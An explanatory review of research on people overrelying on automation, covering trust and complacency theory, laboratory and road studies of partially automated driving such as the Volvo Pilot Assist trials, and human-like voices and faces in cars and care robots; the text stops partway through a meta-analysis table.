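# Overreliance on automation and the effect of human-like voice and appearance in cars and care robots

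## What do overreliance and human likeness mean in a car or a care robot?

Overreliance on automation means leaving more to a machine than its ability warrants. Psychologists and engineers first studied it among pilots, ships' officers and plant operators, who spend long hours supervising equipment that seldom fails. It now also affects drivers whose cars can steer and brake for them, and staff and relatives who use robots and sensors to help care for older, ill or disabled people. Many of these machines have a name, a voice or a face. Manufacturers add these features to make the machines pleasant and easy to use, and researchers have begun to ask whether these features also change how much people trust the machines and how closely they watch them.

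Suppose someone is driving home through a large city in a car with a system such as Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro. Langness writes in *Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD* (2026) that the car is supposed to drive door to door once the driver enters a destination. The system has handled every junction on this route for months. The driver still has to watch the road, and mostly does. Tonight, the driver reads a message that has just arrived while the car approaches a lorry that has stopped without lights.

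In a care home, for example, one carer may be looking after thirty sleeping residents at three in the morning. A sensor beside each bed, or a small robot that patrols the corridor, sends an alert to the carer's handset if somebody falls. The handset has been silent since midnight, so the carer has skipped the two o'clock round to catch up on paperwork. Meanwhile, a resident has slid slowly from the bed to the floor, which the sensor does not detect as a fall.

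### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

The scenes describe what two people did, which does not establish that they trusted their machines too much, because trust is an attitude. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See whose vocabulary much later work uses, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the machine or following its advice.

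Lee and See use a sequence from social psychology to connect trust and reliance. Beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude towards it, which shapes their intention to use it, which leads to action if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of switching a system on often interfere, so what people do may not match what they think of the system. A carer who knows that the sensor misses slow slides, but skips the round because two colleagues are off sick, is relying heavily on a sensor they hardly trust. A driver may also be sure that the car could manage a mountain road but drive it by hand for enjoyment.

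Overtrust, which is trust that exceeds what the machine can do, can likewise occur without overreliance. A driver may wrongly believe that the car recognises every stopped vehicle, but still look ahead because a dashboard camera triggers a chime whenever the driver's eyes wander. The short-staffed carer overrelies on the robot without overtrusting it. Training on the limits of the sensor would not help prevent accidents in the carer's case, because the carer already knows them.

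Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the machine's real ability. Suppose the bed sensor detects nine falls in ten. A carer who counts on it for all ten overtrusts it, a carer who expects it to catch five distrusts it, and a carer who expects about nine is well calibrated. Lee and See also describe resolution and functional specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability, and it is poor in a driver who feels equally safe on a dry motorway and in a snowstorm. Functional specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function. For example, a driver might trust the car to stay in its lane but not to notice a stationary lorry. If the car converses, a driver who does not separate its functions may take good conversation as evidence of good driving.

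Two further terms describe how people use a machine once it is running. Automation complacency means checking automation less often than its failure rate and the stakes require. Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. The driver with the message is complacent, and one glance at the road would have been enough to correct the mistake. An attentive carer who looks in on the residents every hour and tests the handset at the start of each shift is not complacent, but shows automation bias by hearing a thud from room 12, seeing no alert and staying in the chair. Complacency is usually also overreliance, because nobody catches what the machine misses. But people can also overrely while paying full attention, as when a driver switches on automated steering on a road the maker never intended it for and stares anxiously ahead all the way.

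Vigilance, by contrast, is the ability to stay alert for rare events over a long time. It can fail even in a person who fully intends to watch. Long periods without a fault make all of these lapses more likely.

None of the terms implies that anyone gets hurt. A carer who skips a round usually causes no injury, because on most nights nobody falls. Researchers can use a questionnaire to record how much people say they trust a machine, but they need an eye-tracking camera or a log of the carer's rounds to measure reliance, and accident and injury records to measure harm. A high trust score is therefore weak evidence that a driver looks away from the road, and even weaker evidence that the driver will crash.

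People can also rely on automation too little. Lee and See use the established terms "misuse", for relying on automation when one shouldn't, and "disuse", for rejecting automation that works. They illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. In a care home, disuse might mean that a carer who is tired of false alarms mutes the handset. Lowering trust across the board is therefore no remedy, because if the sensor would have caught nine falls in ten, muting it can do more harm than trusting it too much.

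### Who has to watch the road

How closely a driver must watch depends on the level of automation, which the car industry rates on a scale published by the standards body SAE International. The scale runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, full automation in all conditions. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, explains what the person in the driver's seat must do at each level. At Levels 0 to 2, that person is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, and "must constantly supervise". Level 2, or partial automation, is the first level at which the car both steers and controls its speed, so the driver has little to do except watch.

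According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a system at Level 3 or above performs the complete driving task while it is on. At Level 3, conditional automation, the driver may attend to other things but must drive when the system requests it. Researchers call this return to manual control a takeover and judge it by its speed and quality. At Levels 4 and 5, the system never requires anyone to take over. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the scale, gives a rule that works in most cases: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The guide also notes that the levels describe features, not whole vehicles, so one car can have both a Level 2 and a Level 3 feature, and its driver has to know which one is running.

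Commercial language does not always make the driver's duty clear. In *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, King (2026) calls MB.Drive Assist Pro a "Level 2++" system, a level that does not exist on the SAE scale. The plus signs indicate to a buyer how much of the journey the car can handle, but the driver's duty is the same as at Level 2.

In a driverless taxi, PAVE's example of Level 4, nobody inside has to watch the road, and the vehicle may not even have pedals or a steering wheel. Trust still affects whether a passenger books the ride, but falling asleep during it does not make a crash more likely, because safety does not depend on the passenger's attention. The company that builds and runs the fleet is responsible for safety.

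Care robots have no scale in such common use. Whether a night carer must check on a resident depends on the home's rules, its staffing and the resident's condition. The resident may also overrely on the robot. A resident who believes that it always calls for help may lie on the floor after a fall and wait, even with an alarm button within reach.

### Human-like cues and what users make of them

A human-like cue is a designed feature, such as a face or voice, that resembles a person's. Users anthropomorphize a machine when they attribute human qualities to it, above all a mind. Either can occur without the other. People name robot vacuum cleaners that have neither face nor voice, and a commuter may use a talking dashboard character as if it were a row of buttons. Only users' responses can show whether a cue has led them to anthropomorphize the machine.

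The easiest human-like cue to supply is a name, which often comes with a gender. In *MINI presents Spike, the digital character for the new model family*, BMW Group's 2023 announcement of a cartoon dog for MINI cars, Kremser refers to Spike as "he". A voice conveys more through pitch, warmth and rhythm, and Mercedes-Benz has promoted an "emotional neural voice" as a source of empathy. A system can also speak as "I" or "we", where an older navigation system would only announce the next turn. A face may be just two eyes on a round screen. A body can be a humanoid frame, a soft toy or a ball on the dashboard. It need not look human, since an animal that seems pleased or worried also invites the user to imagine a mind. Movement ranges from a turn of the head to an open hand.

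Designers tend to combine these cues, which makes it hard to tell what each one does, as a small experiment shows. In *Robot-Like In-Vehicle Agent for a Level 3 Automated Vehicle*, Zeng and Bazilinskyy built a round-headed dashboard robot and tested it on 12 people. The participants watched a motorway drive from a video game for four and a half minutes and did their usual reading or messaging, as if the car were driving itself. In the plain version, a robotic voice gave short notices such as "Enter the highway ahead." In the other two versions, the robot introduced itself as Eva and asked "shall we overtake it?", while it either changed its facial expression or turned its body. Nobody preferred the plain voice, and average workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 33 with that version, 23 with the facial expressions and 18 with the gestures.

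We cannot conclude from the experiment that the face or the gestures caused the improvement, because the name, the wording and the amount of information changed too, and every participant heard the plain voice first. The two researchers also did not measure reliance. Participants found the drive less tiring and more pleasant, but this does not show whether they would watch the road less or more.

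### Products in late 2026

An in-vehicle agent is a voice, a screen character or a small robot that talks with the people in a car. The best-known physical one is NOMI, from the Chinese carmaker NIO, a black ball on the dashboard that can turn its head and show expressions on a screen. NIO's founder, William Li, told reporters in November 2026 that the company had sold 800,000 of them since 2018, according to 爱范儿's *对话蔚来李斌* (2026). NIO is unusually frank about wanting customers to anthropomorphise NOMI. When an owner asked for a clock on the screen, Li refused. Qin Lihong, NIO's president, explained that the screen is NOMI's face to anyone who regards it as a companion with feelings.

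NIO also rebuilt NOMI this year around a large language model that can operate about 3,000 vehicle functions, including the seats, air conditioning, navigation and media, according to 凤凰网科技's *蔚来重写NOMI底层架构* (2026). If someone sets the temperature and then adds "only my side", the new version uses the conversation and the seat position to interpret the request. Monika (2026), in *NIO unveils NWM 3.0, NOMI Intelligence 4.0 at NIO IN 2026*, puts the first regulatory filing in early December 2026, with distribution to follow.

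Mercedes-Benz lets drivers choose a character for the central screen. Its *The new MBUX generation and the MBUX Virtual Assistant* (2026) lists an avatar in the shape of the company's star, a human-like figure that emerges from a cloud of stars, and an expressive face meant to create "an even stronger connection on a personal level". For each question, the assistant in the new C-Class picks whichever of ChatGPT, Microsoft Bing and Google Gemini suits it best, according to PCWPlus' *Három mesterséges intelligenciát költöztet az új C-osztályba a Mercedes*. In Jalopnik's *Mercedes Wants You To Have Real, Natural Conversations*, Mercedes software chief Magnus Östberg credits the assistant with bringing "more trust and empathy" to the relationship between car and driver, but he does not specify what the trust is in. MINI's character Spike is an English bulldog that, in MINI's words, shows "curiosity,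 joy or concentration" as it responds to commands.

Other assistants are mainly a voice. Google began installing Gemini in cars with its Android Automotive software in June, according to Ubergizmo's *Gemini AI Officially Rolls Out To Android Automotive* (2026). General Motors started its own rollout of Gemini in 2026. It plans to add its own assistant alongside Gemini, according to Walford's *GM to Build It's Own AI in-Dash Assistant* (2026). In October, a version of Gemini that draws on the user's personal information reached Android Auto, which runs from the driver's phone. In *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto*, Bonifacic (2026) expects this version to reach cars with built-in Google software within months.

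In nearly all of these cars, the voice assistant is separate from the driving software. Hardin (2026), in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, observes that NOMI, the Mercedes assistant and Spike mostly handle information and entertainment, while other software controls the steering and brakes. NIO, for example, presented the new NOMI and its new driver-assistance model as two separate technologies at its November event. An agent without access to the driving software can explain a sudden lane change only by guessing from what the car did, as a passenger would, yet it speaks with the car's authority. Hardin worries that occupants will think it knows more than it does. This is a position paper, and Hardin acknowledges that nobody has yet studied how occupants react when they learn that the two systems are separate.

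Drivers do not appear eager to hand everything over to the car. Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, asked 126 people, most of them in Germany, how independently a car should carry out 14 functions. On their scale, 0 means that the user acts without help, 1 that the system makes suggestions, 2 that it acts after approval and 4 that it acts on its own. Most averages fell between 1 and 2, including overtaking at 1.48, but weather updates averaged 2.77 and starting a film 0.53. These are stated preferences about imagined functions, and people who want a say in every decision may still approve suggestions without reading them after a year of good ones.

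Care robots help older, ill or disabled people, or their carers, and the term covers very different machines. Companion robots include Paro, a furry robotic seal from Japan that responds to touch and sound but does not speak. Reminder robots prompt people to take medicine or drink water. One of these is ElliQ, a tabletop robot that Intuition Robotics began to sell in 2022. It has a lamp-like head that swivels towards the user, and it starts conversations unprompted. Monitoring is mostly done by bed mats, radar units and cameras, which have no human-like cues, though some mobile robots patrol corridors. Lifting devices such as Fuji's Hug, which helps a seated person to stand, look like equipment. Robear, a Japanese lifting robot with a bear's face, remained a research prototype. Humanoid robots for the home are only now arriving. The company 1X opened orders for its NEO in October 2025 at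 $20,000, with first deliveries planned for 2026. Human operators are to control it remotely for chores it cannot yet do by itself.

In care, as in cars, separate systems thus often provide the cues and perform the safety tasks. Paro has a face and fur, but nobody's life depends on it, while the sensor in room 12, on which a life may well depend, is a plastic box. Reminder robots and home humanoids combine the two, since the same machine chats over breakfast and is supposed to remind the person to take their heart tablets.

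### Standardised effect sizes

A standardised effect size, written d or SMD, is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores, usually their standard deviation. If drivers with a talking agent rate their trust at 5.0 out of 7 on average, drivers without one rate it at 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1.0, then d is 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Because the original units cancel out, researchers can compare studies that used different questionnaires.

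## Why do people stop watching automation that works well?

The driver who read a message and the carer who skipped a round had both spent months with a machine that worked. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why this position is hard for anyone, drawing mostly on industrial control rooms and sometimes on aircraft. Designers who regarded the human operator as unreliable and inefficient automated whatever they could. They left the operator to do the tasks they did not know how to automate, watch the automatic system, and take over when it went wrong.

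Bainbridge argued, citing laboratory work by Mackworth, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm itself stops working. Keeping a log is a traditional way to make operators pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even alert staff face what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than they do, since they have no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

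Taking over is also hard, because operators who only watch lose their manual skill. A practised operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few small adjustments, while an unpractised one overshoots and has to correct. Operators also usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the most spending on training.

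Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on other people's experiments and experience in industry, with no new measurements. In one of its anecdotes, the night operators at an automated plant turned off the automatic control and ran the process by hand unless a manager was there to stop them. Boredom and pride in a skill can lead people to reject good automation as well as to neglect it.

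### A test in a simulated cockpit

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that steady automation makes people miss its failures. Of the 40 participants, 24 worked on three tasks at once in a flight simulation on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target and managed the fuel in a set of tanks. An automatic routine handled the third task, detecting faults on a set of engine gauges, and participants had to step in only when it missed one.

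The gauges went wrong 16 times in every ten minutes. For some participants the routine always caught 14 of the 16 faults, and for others it always caught nine. For the remaining participants it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed four sessions of 30 minutes.

Participants whose automation varied in reliability detected 82% of the faults it missed, compared with 33% for those whose automation had constant reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. The variable automation was, on average, as reliable as the two constant versions combined, so the overall number of failures cannot explain the result. People seem to have checked the automation more when they could not decide how reliable it was.

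The other 16 participants had only the gauges to watch, and they detected failures very well whether or not the automation's reliability changed. People missed failures when they had something else to do, so steady automation did not simply make them drowsy. This fits a driver dealing with a message or a carer doing paperwork better than someone staring at an empty road.

Singh, Tiwari and Singh later ran a similar flight simulation with 120 non-pilots, who first trained with the automation for either 30 or 60 minutes. Constant high reliability again increased complacency.

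### Complacency as a way of dividing attention

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research that followed and attributed complacency to how people divide their attention, rather than to laziness or a fault of character. Someone with several tasks spends the most time on those that seem to need it, and a task that a machine has handled well for an hour does not seem to. When the person checks less and nothing bad happens, they check even less. This also explains why the participants who had only the gauges to watch did so well, since no other task competed for their attention.

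The review found complacency among experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. That makes sense, because practice with a system that works gives people more experience of not needing to watch it. Automation bias also affected experts. It occurred in teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

Training seems to help when it gives people direct experience of the machine being wrong, which ordinary use of a good machine seldom provides. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. People who saw some wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than people who did not, although they still did not check everything.

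### Vigilance, low workload and lost awareness

People partly choose how to divide their attention, but this does not explain why people who mean to watch still miss things. Three other mechanisms may be involved.

The oldest finding is that vigilance declines over time. In the 1940s, Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They caught about 85% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 75% after that. When signals are rare, watchers come to expect none, so they need stronger evidence before they respond. Holding attention on a dull display is also tiring, and people report that it takes effort. They may respond later and less often even while looking at the display. A fall of ten percentage points is serious if each miss can kill someone, but it is much milder than Bainbridge's "impossible" suggests.

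Low workload may also reduce the amount of attention a person has available. Young and Stanton proposed this in 2002 as malleable attentional resources theory. In their account, a person's supply of attention shrinks to fit the task, whereas the usual assumption is that the supply is fixed and an easy task leaves plenty to spare. A driver whose car does the steering would soon have little attention available, and when a lorry appeared, demand would rise faster than the supply could recover. Their evidence came from a driving simulator, where people with more automation solved fewer side puzzles for each second they spent looking at them.

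The theory applies only if automation lowers workload. This is uncertain in cars, where supervising a system that might make a mistake can itself be work. Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe existing findings as mixed in the introduction to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones). In some experiments partial automation produced an unsuitable level of workload, and in others workload was similar to that of manual driving.

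Automation can reduce situation awareness, which is what a person knows about their surroundings at a given moment. Endsley, whose definition most researchers use, divides it into noticing what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A driver in manual control does all three as part of driving, because choosing a gap in the traffic requires knowing where the other cars are. Once the car chooses the gaps, the driver has less reason to look. The driver's knowledge of the traffic gradually goes out of date, and when the car fails, the driver has to rebuild it before deciding what to do.

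Bainbridge had described much the same thing in control rooms. Some operators who ran a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from automation in a hurry, which in a car may mean within a few seconds, doesn't have that time and must act on whatever information is immediately visible.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. Some of this association may arise because skilled people both know more about what is going on and perform better.

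### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people lose awareness because a machine is doing their work, then the more of it the machine does, the worse they should cope when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation rises as a machine takes over more of a task, especially the later stages. A collision warning system interprets the scene and leaves the driver to act, while a car that steers around an obstacle also chooses and carries out the action.

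In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the main evidence, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Three of them had co-written the meta-analysis. A higher degree of automation went with better performance while the machine worked (an average correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse performance after it failed (−0.34). Situation awareness also fell as automation increased (−0.29).

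Performance after a failure dropped most when the machine went from interpreting information to choosing what to do. Across the experiments that included this change, its correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. People who still have to make the choice apparently stay aware enough of the situation to cope without the machine.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because only six experiments crossed the line and not all of them measured what happened after a failure. Of the nine experiments in the full set that did, five found the drop. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rankings, which can indicate the direction of the effect and how consistently it appeared, but not how many more accidents to expect. Most participants were students.

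Experienced professionals may behave differently. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed operating crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator, where a computer system helped them carry out written procedures. The crews' situation awareness improved as the degree of automation rose, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled failures.

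Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not really tested the effect. A valve in the plant failed, but the procedure system never did, and a working system might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The awareness questionnaire tested whether operators knew which readings were important, and a well-trained operator can know that without knowing whether a valve is open or closed. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might also have missed a real difference. The operators also reported feeling more out of touch with the process when the level of automation was higher.

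The criticism of the awareness measure is convincing. The point about the valve is weaker, because real automation often fails when something it depends on fails. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor sent false readings to software that then acted as programmed. Jamieson and Skraaning had also raised a broader objection in an earlier exchange. They doubt that results from simple tasks can predict performance in complex systems, because they believe the two kinds of system differ in kind, not just in degree. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

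A more recent experiment in simulated air traffic control suggests that the degree of automation may be too coarse a measure. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examined two aids used together. One only highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict, and the other did more of the controller's work. The highlighting could help people when the more powerful aid failed, as long as the highlighting was still correct. When both failed, people detected fewer of the more powerful aid's failures, apparently because they had let the highlighting direct their attention. Using a simpler aid to keep a person involved therefore works only if that aid is dependable.

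Nuclear crews are a doubtful comparison for drivers. They are licensed for their specific job, train for emergencies and work in teams, while someone who buys a car with Level 2 automation usually does none of this. The laboratory volunteers are closer to ordinary drivers in skill, but they used unfamiliar equipment for only an hour or two.

### What fifty good hours teach a driver

In the cockpit simulation, even the better constant routine missed a fault every five minutes on average, and nobody could sell a car that failed that often. Most experiments present several failures in one sitting because researchers cannot wait months for one. But people often respond badly to the first failure and better to later ones, so these experiments may make people look more careful than they are with a product that hardly ever fails.

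Suppose a car's automation has a critical failure, one that will cause a crash unless the driver steps in, once per 100 hours on average. Assume failures are independent and equally likely at any time. The probability of seeing none in *t* hours is then e^(−t/100). After 50 hours, roughly ten weeks of commuting for an hour each working day, about 607 out of 1,000 drivers would have seen no failure, 303 would have seen one and 90 would have seen two or more. Most drivers would therefore have only failure-free trips to judge the car by.

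People learn little from this absence of failures. Suppose a driver thinks it equally likely that the car fails once per 100 hours or once per 10,000 hours. The better car would get through 50 hours without a failure 99.5% of the time, and the worse one 61% of the time. After 50 hours without a failure, the driver should be only about 62% confident of having the better car, but could easily feel much surer.

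Drivers can also look away often without consequence. If a driver looks away a tenth of the time, at moments unrelated to the failures, a failure will coincide with a lapse only once per 1,000 hours on average. About 95% of such drivers would get through 50 hours without this happening. They have been taking a risk every day, but have learned from experience to think it is safe.

A simple rule is that automation is worth watching when the probability of a failure, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of watching. Suppose an unwatched failure always leads to a crash that costs £50,000, a watching driver always prevents it, and the driver would pay £10 for an hour free to read. If the car fails once every 100 hours, the expected loss from an unwatched hour is £500, so the driver should watch. At one failure every 10,000 hours, the expected loss falls to £5 and the driver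 should read. For a companion robot that occasionally plays the wrong song, the loss is too small to make checking worthwhile.

### Is it rational to look less?

The rule implies that people should check reliable machines less, which complicates research on complacency. Moray and Inagaki raised this objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). Someone with several things to watch should look most often at those that change most or matter most. Even someone who does this perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a reliable machine fails, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To show complacency, researchers would need to work out the best possible rate of checking and find that people fall below it.

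This is a fair criticism of the 1993 experiment. Parasuraman and colleagues counted the failures that people detected, but we can't tell from a detection rate of 33% how often people looked at the gauges or how often they should have. Perhaps they were right to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. The difference between the groups is harder to explain this way, because both had the same tasks and a similar average number of failures. But changing reliability might be a good reason to check more often, so the difference doesn't settle whether people checked too rarely.

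Parasuraman and Manzey largely accepted this objection. By their definition, people are complacent only if they check less than some standard or optimal rate and this visibly affects performance. The definition used here likewise refers to the failure rate and the stakes. Bahner and colleagues compared people's checking with such a standard. They knew which readings a person would have to open to confirm each of the aid's diagnoses, and they recorded which ones people opened. People opened fewer than they needed to, and those who went on to follow a wrong diagnosis had tended to check especially little. The standard was full verification, though, and someone in a hurry could reasonably settle for less.

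The objection is strongest when people know how reliable the machine is, which drivers rarely do. In the invented example, the driver who has had 50 clean hours is 62% confident of having the better car. The 38% chance of having the worse one brings the expected loss from an unwatched hour to about £190, while watching costs £10. Reading would become the better choice only after about 460 clean hours, or nearly two years of commuting. A software update that changed how the car drives could make much of that experience out of date.

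The answer also depends on whose losses the driver counts. If the crash kills someone and the loss is £2 million instead of £50,000, the expected loss is £200 for each unwatched hour even in the better car, and no number of trouble-free hours would justify reading. A driver who thinks only of the repair bill may be rational to look away, but pedestrians and people in other cars share the risk and have no say in the decision.

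## How much does drivers' attention fall when the car steers itself?

Researchers have followed drivers through weeks of ordinary traffic and mostly found that people look away from the road more when the car steers. The size of the increase, and whether it grows with practice, depend a good deal on what the researchers measured.

### Measuring a driver's attention

Researchers can't observe attention directly, so they infer it from other measurements, most often gaze. Cameras track where the driver's eyes point, and researchers calculate the share of time the driver looks away from the road, how often, and for how long at a stretch. Long glances matter most because earlier research links them to crashes. In 2013 the American road safety regulator published guidelines for dashboard screens, under which a task counts as distracting if single glances last more than two seconds and the whole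 task takes the driver's eyes off the road for more than 12 seconds. Vasta and Biondi point out that the regulator had manual driving in mind, so the limits may not suit a car that steers itself. Gaze tracking also can't detect when a driver faces the road but is thinking about something else.

Ordinary video can show a driver holding a phone, eating a sandwich or taking their hands off the wheel, and anyone can check the researchers' coding afterwards. Hands on the wheel indicate that a driver could steer quickly, but the driver may not have noticed the lorry ahead.

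In a detection response task, the driver presses a button whenever a light, buzz or sound comes, every three to five seconds. A busy driver has less attention for the signal, so researchers usually take slow presses as a sign of high workload. Vasta and Biondi warn that slow presses can also come from a driver with too little to do. Slow presses may therefore mean that the driver is working hard to supervise the car or is partly disengaged.

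Takeover time is the time from a warning, or from when a hazard becomes visible, to the driver's first deliberate use of the pedals or steering wheel. It is the measure closest to what matters in an emergency. But researchers have to stage the emergency, so they mostly measure takeover time in simulators, and they can properly surprise each person only once. A driver may also respond quickly but badly, for example by swerving into the next lane.

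### Four weeks with a Volvo

The best-known road trials come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The earlier one, described in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan and others, 2021), had ten volunteers each drive a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe gap to the vehicle in front, and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that also steers to keep the car centred in its lane. Drivers were supposed to keep their hands on the wheel throughout. The researchers counted them as disengaged if they were handling a phone or other electronics, or had taken both hands off the wheel.

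IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that when the volunteers first got the cars, they showed signs of inattention about equally often whether they were driving by hand or using either system. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show these signs with Pilot Assist as they had been at the start. Hagerty's *Study highlights the dangers of partially autonomous cars* quotes Reagan as saying that drivers who had got used to Pilot Assist were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

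Drivers who steer themselves rarely take both hands off the wheel, so hands-free driving could still be uncommon even after a twelvefold increase. Vasta and Biondi, who included this trial in their meta-analysis, report no overall difference in side activities between Pilot Assist and manual driving. Phone handling did rise, but only in the later part of the trial.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) applied the same analysis to three groups of ten, ten and nine people. All 29 drove a 2017 Volvo S90, and the team gathered the data over three years, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. Volvo's software changed twice in that time, according to Motor1's *IIHS*. The researchers used video to estimate the odds that a driver was distracted by something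 that needed eyes and hands, or had no hands on the wheel. They compared these odds across manual driving, adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, and between the first two weeks and the last two.

In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to be distracted or hands-free with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. Two of the groups had got worse since the first two weeks, much as the original ten volunteers had. The group of nine had not, because its members were already often distracted and hands-free when the trial began. Reagan and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that these people may have relaxed sooner because they drove a lot on the kind of road where the system works well.

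The new software may also explain the differences between groups, but Reagan told The Washington Times (2024) that the team could not say whether it played any part. With nine or ten people in each group, two or three unusually careless drivers could also account for much of the pattern. The newspaper reports that the Volvo drivers were distracted around 30% of the time, a figure that covers eating and grooming as well as electronics.

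The volunteers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. Someone who already wants to answer a message may turn it on to make that easier, in which case the automation didn't prompt the distraction. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing only motorway driving, but they could not remove it. The distinction matters little to pedestrians and other drivers, because either way the person in the Volvo is leaving more to the car than its maker allows.

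### The commuters in Utah

Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) at the University of Utah reached a more reassuring conclusion in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, which combined a controlled road experiment, several weeks of filmed commuting and a series of questionnaires. The study had 30 drivers aged 18 to 55, according to a summary of the same title by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), the charity that published the work. None had used Level 2 automation before, and each trained on one of five cars equipped with it.

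In the experiment, participants drove two stretches of motorway, one more demanding than the other, with the automation on and with it off, while a researcher sat in the car. They responded more slowly on the detection task when the automation was on, which the foundation interprets as a sign of higher workload and closer attention to the road. Their electrical brain activity, recorded at the same time, did not show the same pattern.

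The participants repeated the experiment after six to eight weeks with the car. On the easier stretch, the detection task now showed a lower workload under automation. Strayer and colleagues conclude that practice had led people to pay less attention to driving there.

Having too little to do can also slow a driver's responses, but it seems less likely that the automation dulled the novices at first and that practice made them more alert. People supervising an unfamiliar machine on a public motorway, with a scientist beside them, have good reason to be tense. Other evidence from the same drivers points to growing relaxation. During the commuting phase, the cars issued more and more warnings as the weeks went by, and the drivers said in questionnaires that they felt increasingly comfortable letting their minds wander.

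In the commuting phase, drivers took up more side activities over time both with the automation and in manual driving, which is evidence against a simple account of overreliance. The foundation suggests that people were becoming comfortable with multitasking in that particular car, regardless of the automation. They used the automation more than 70% of the time, a share that hardly changed, and used it less when driving was demanding. Using it made no difference to how tired or fidgety they appeared.

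The gap in attention between automated and manual driving grew among the Volvo drivers, while the Utah drivers became more distracted in both modes. Some of this difference may come from the measures, since the Volvo team also checked whether drivers took their hands off the wheel, which they can do more easily when the car steers. The cars also differed. Neither trial had more than 30 people, so chance could explain much of the remaining difference.

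Drivers new to the automation, at least, seem to stay about as alert as they would be in manual driving. Lohani and others (*No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, 2021) tested 71 people on real motorways in four cars. Heart rate, heart rate variability and responses on the detection task were the same with the automation on or off, both in drivers aged 21 to 40 and in those aged 41 to 64. The statistical analysis strongly supported the conclusion that there was no difference, rather than merely failing to find one. But these drivers were new to the technology and drove for about 80 minutes, and the Volvo trial also found little difference at that stage.

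### What 41 studies show together

Vasta and Biondi pooled experiments from 41 papers, with 1,482 participants in total, and converted the results into standardised effect sizes. The experiments compared partial automation with manual driving, about half of them on real roads and half in simulators. In the table, a positive number means the measure was higher with the automation on.

| Outcome | Groups of drivers | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
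|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload, all measures | 26 | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road | 17 | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side activities, all studies | 10 | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Side activities, real roads | 7 | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |
| Side activities, simulators | 3 | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |

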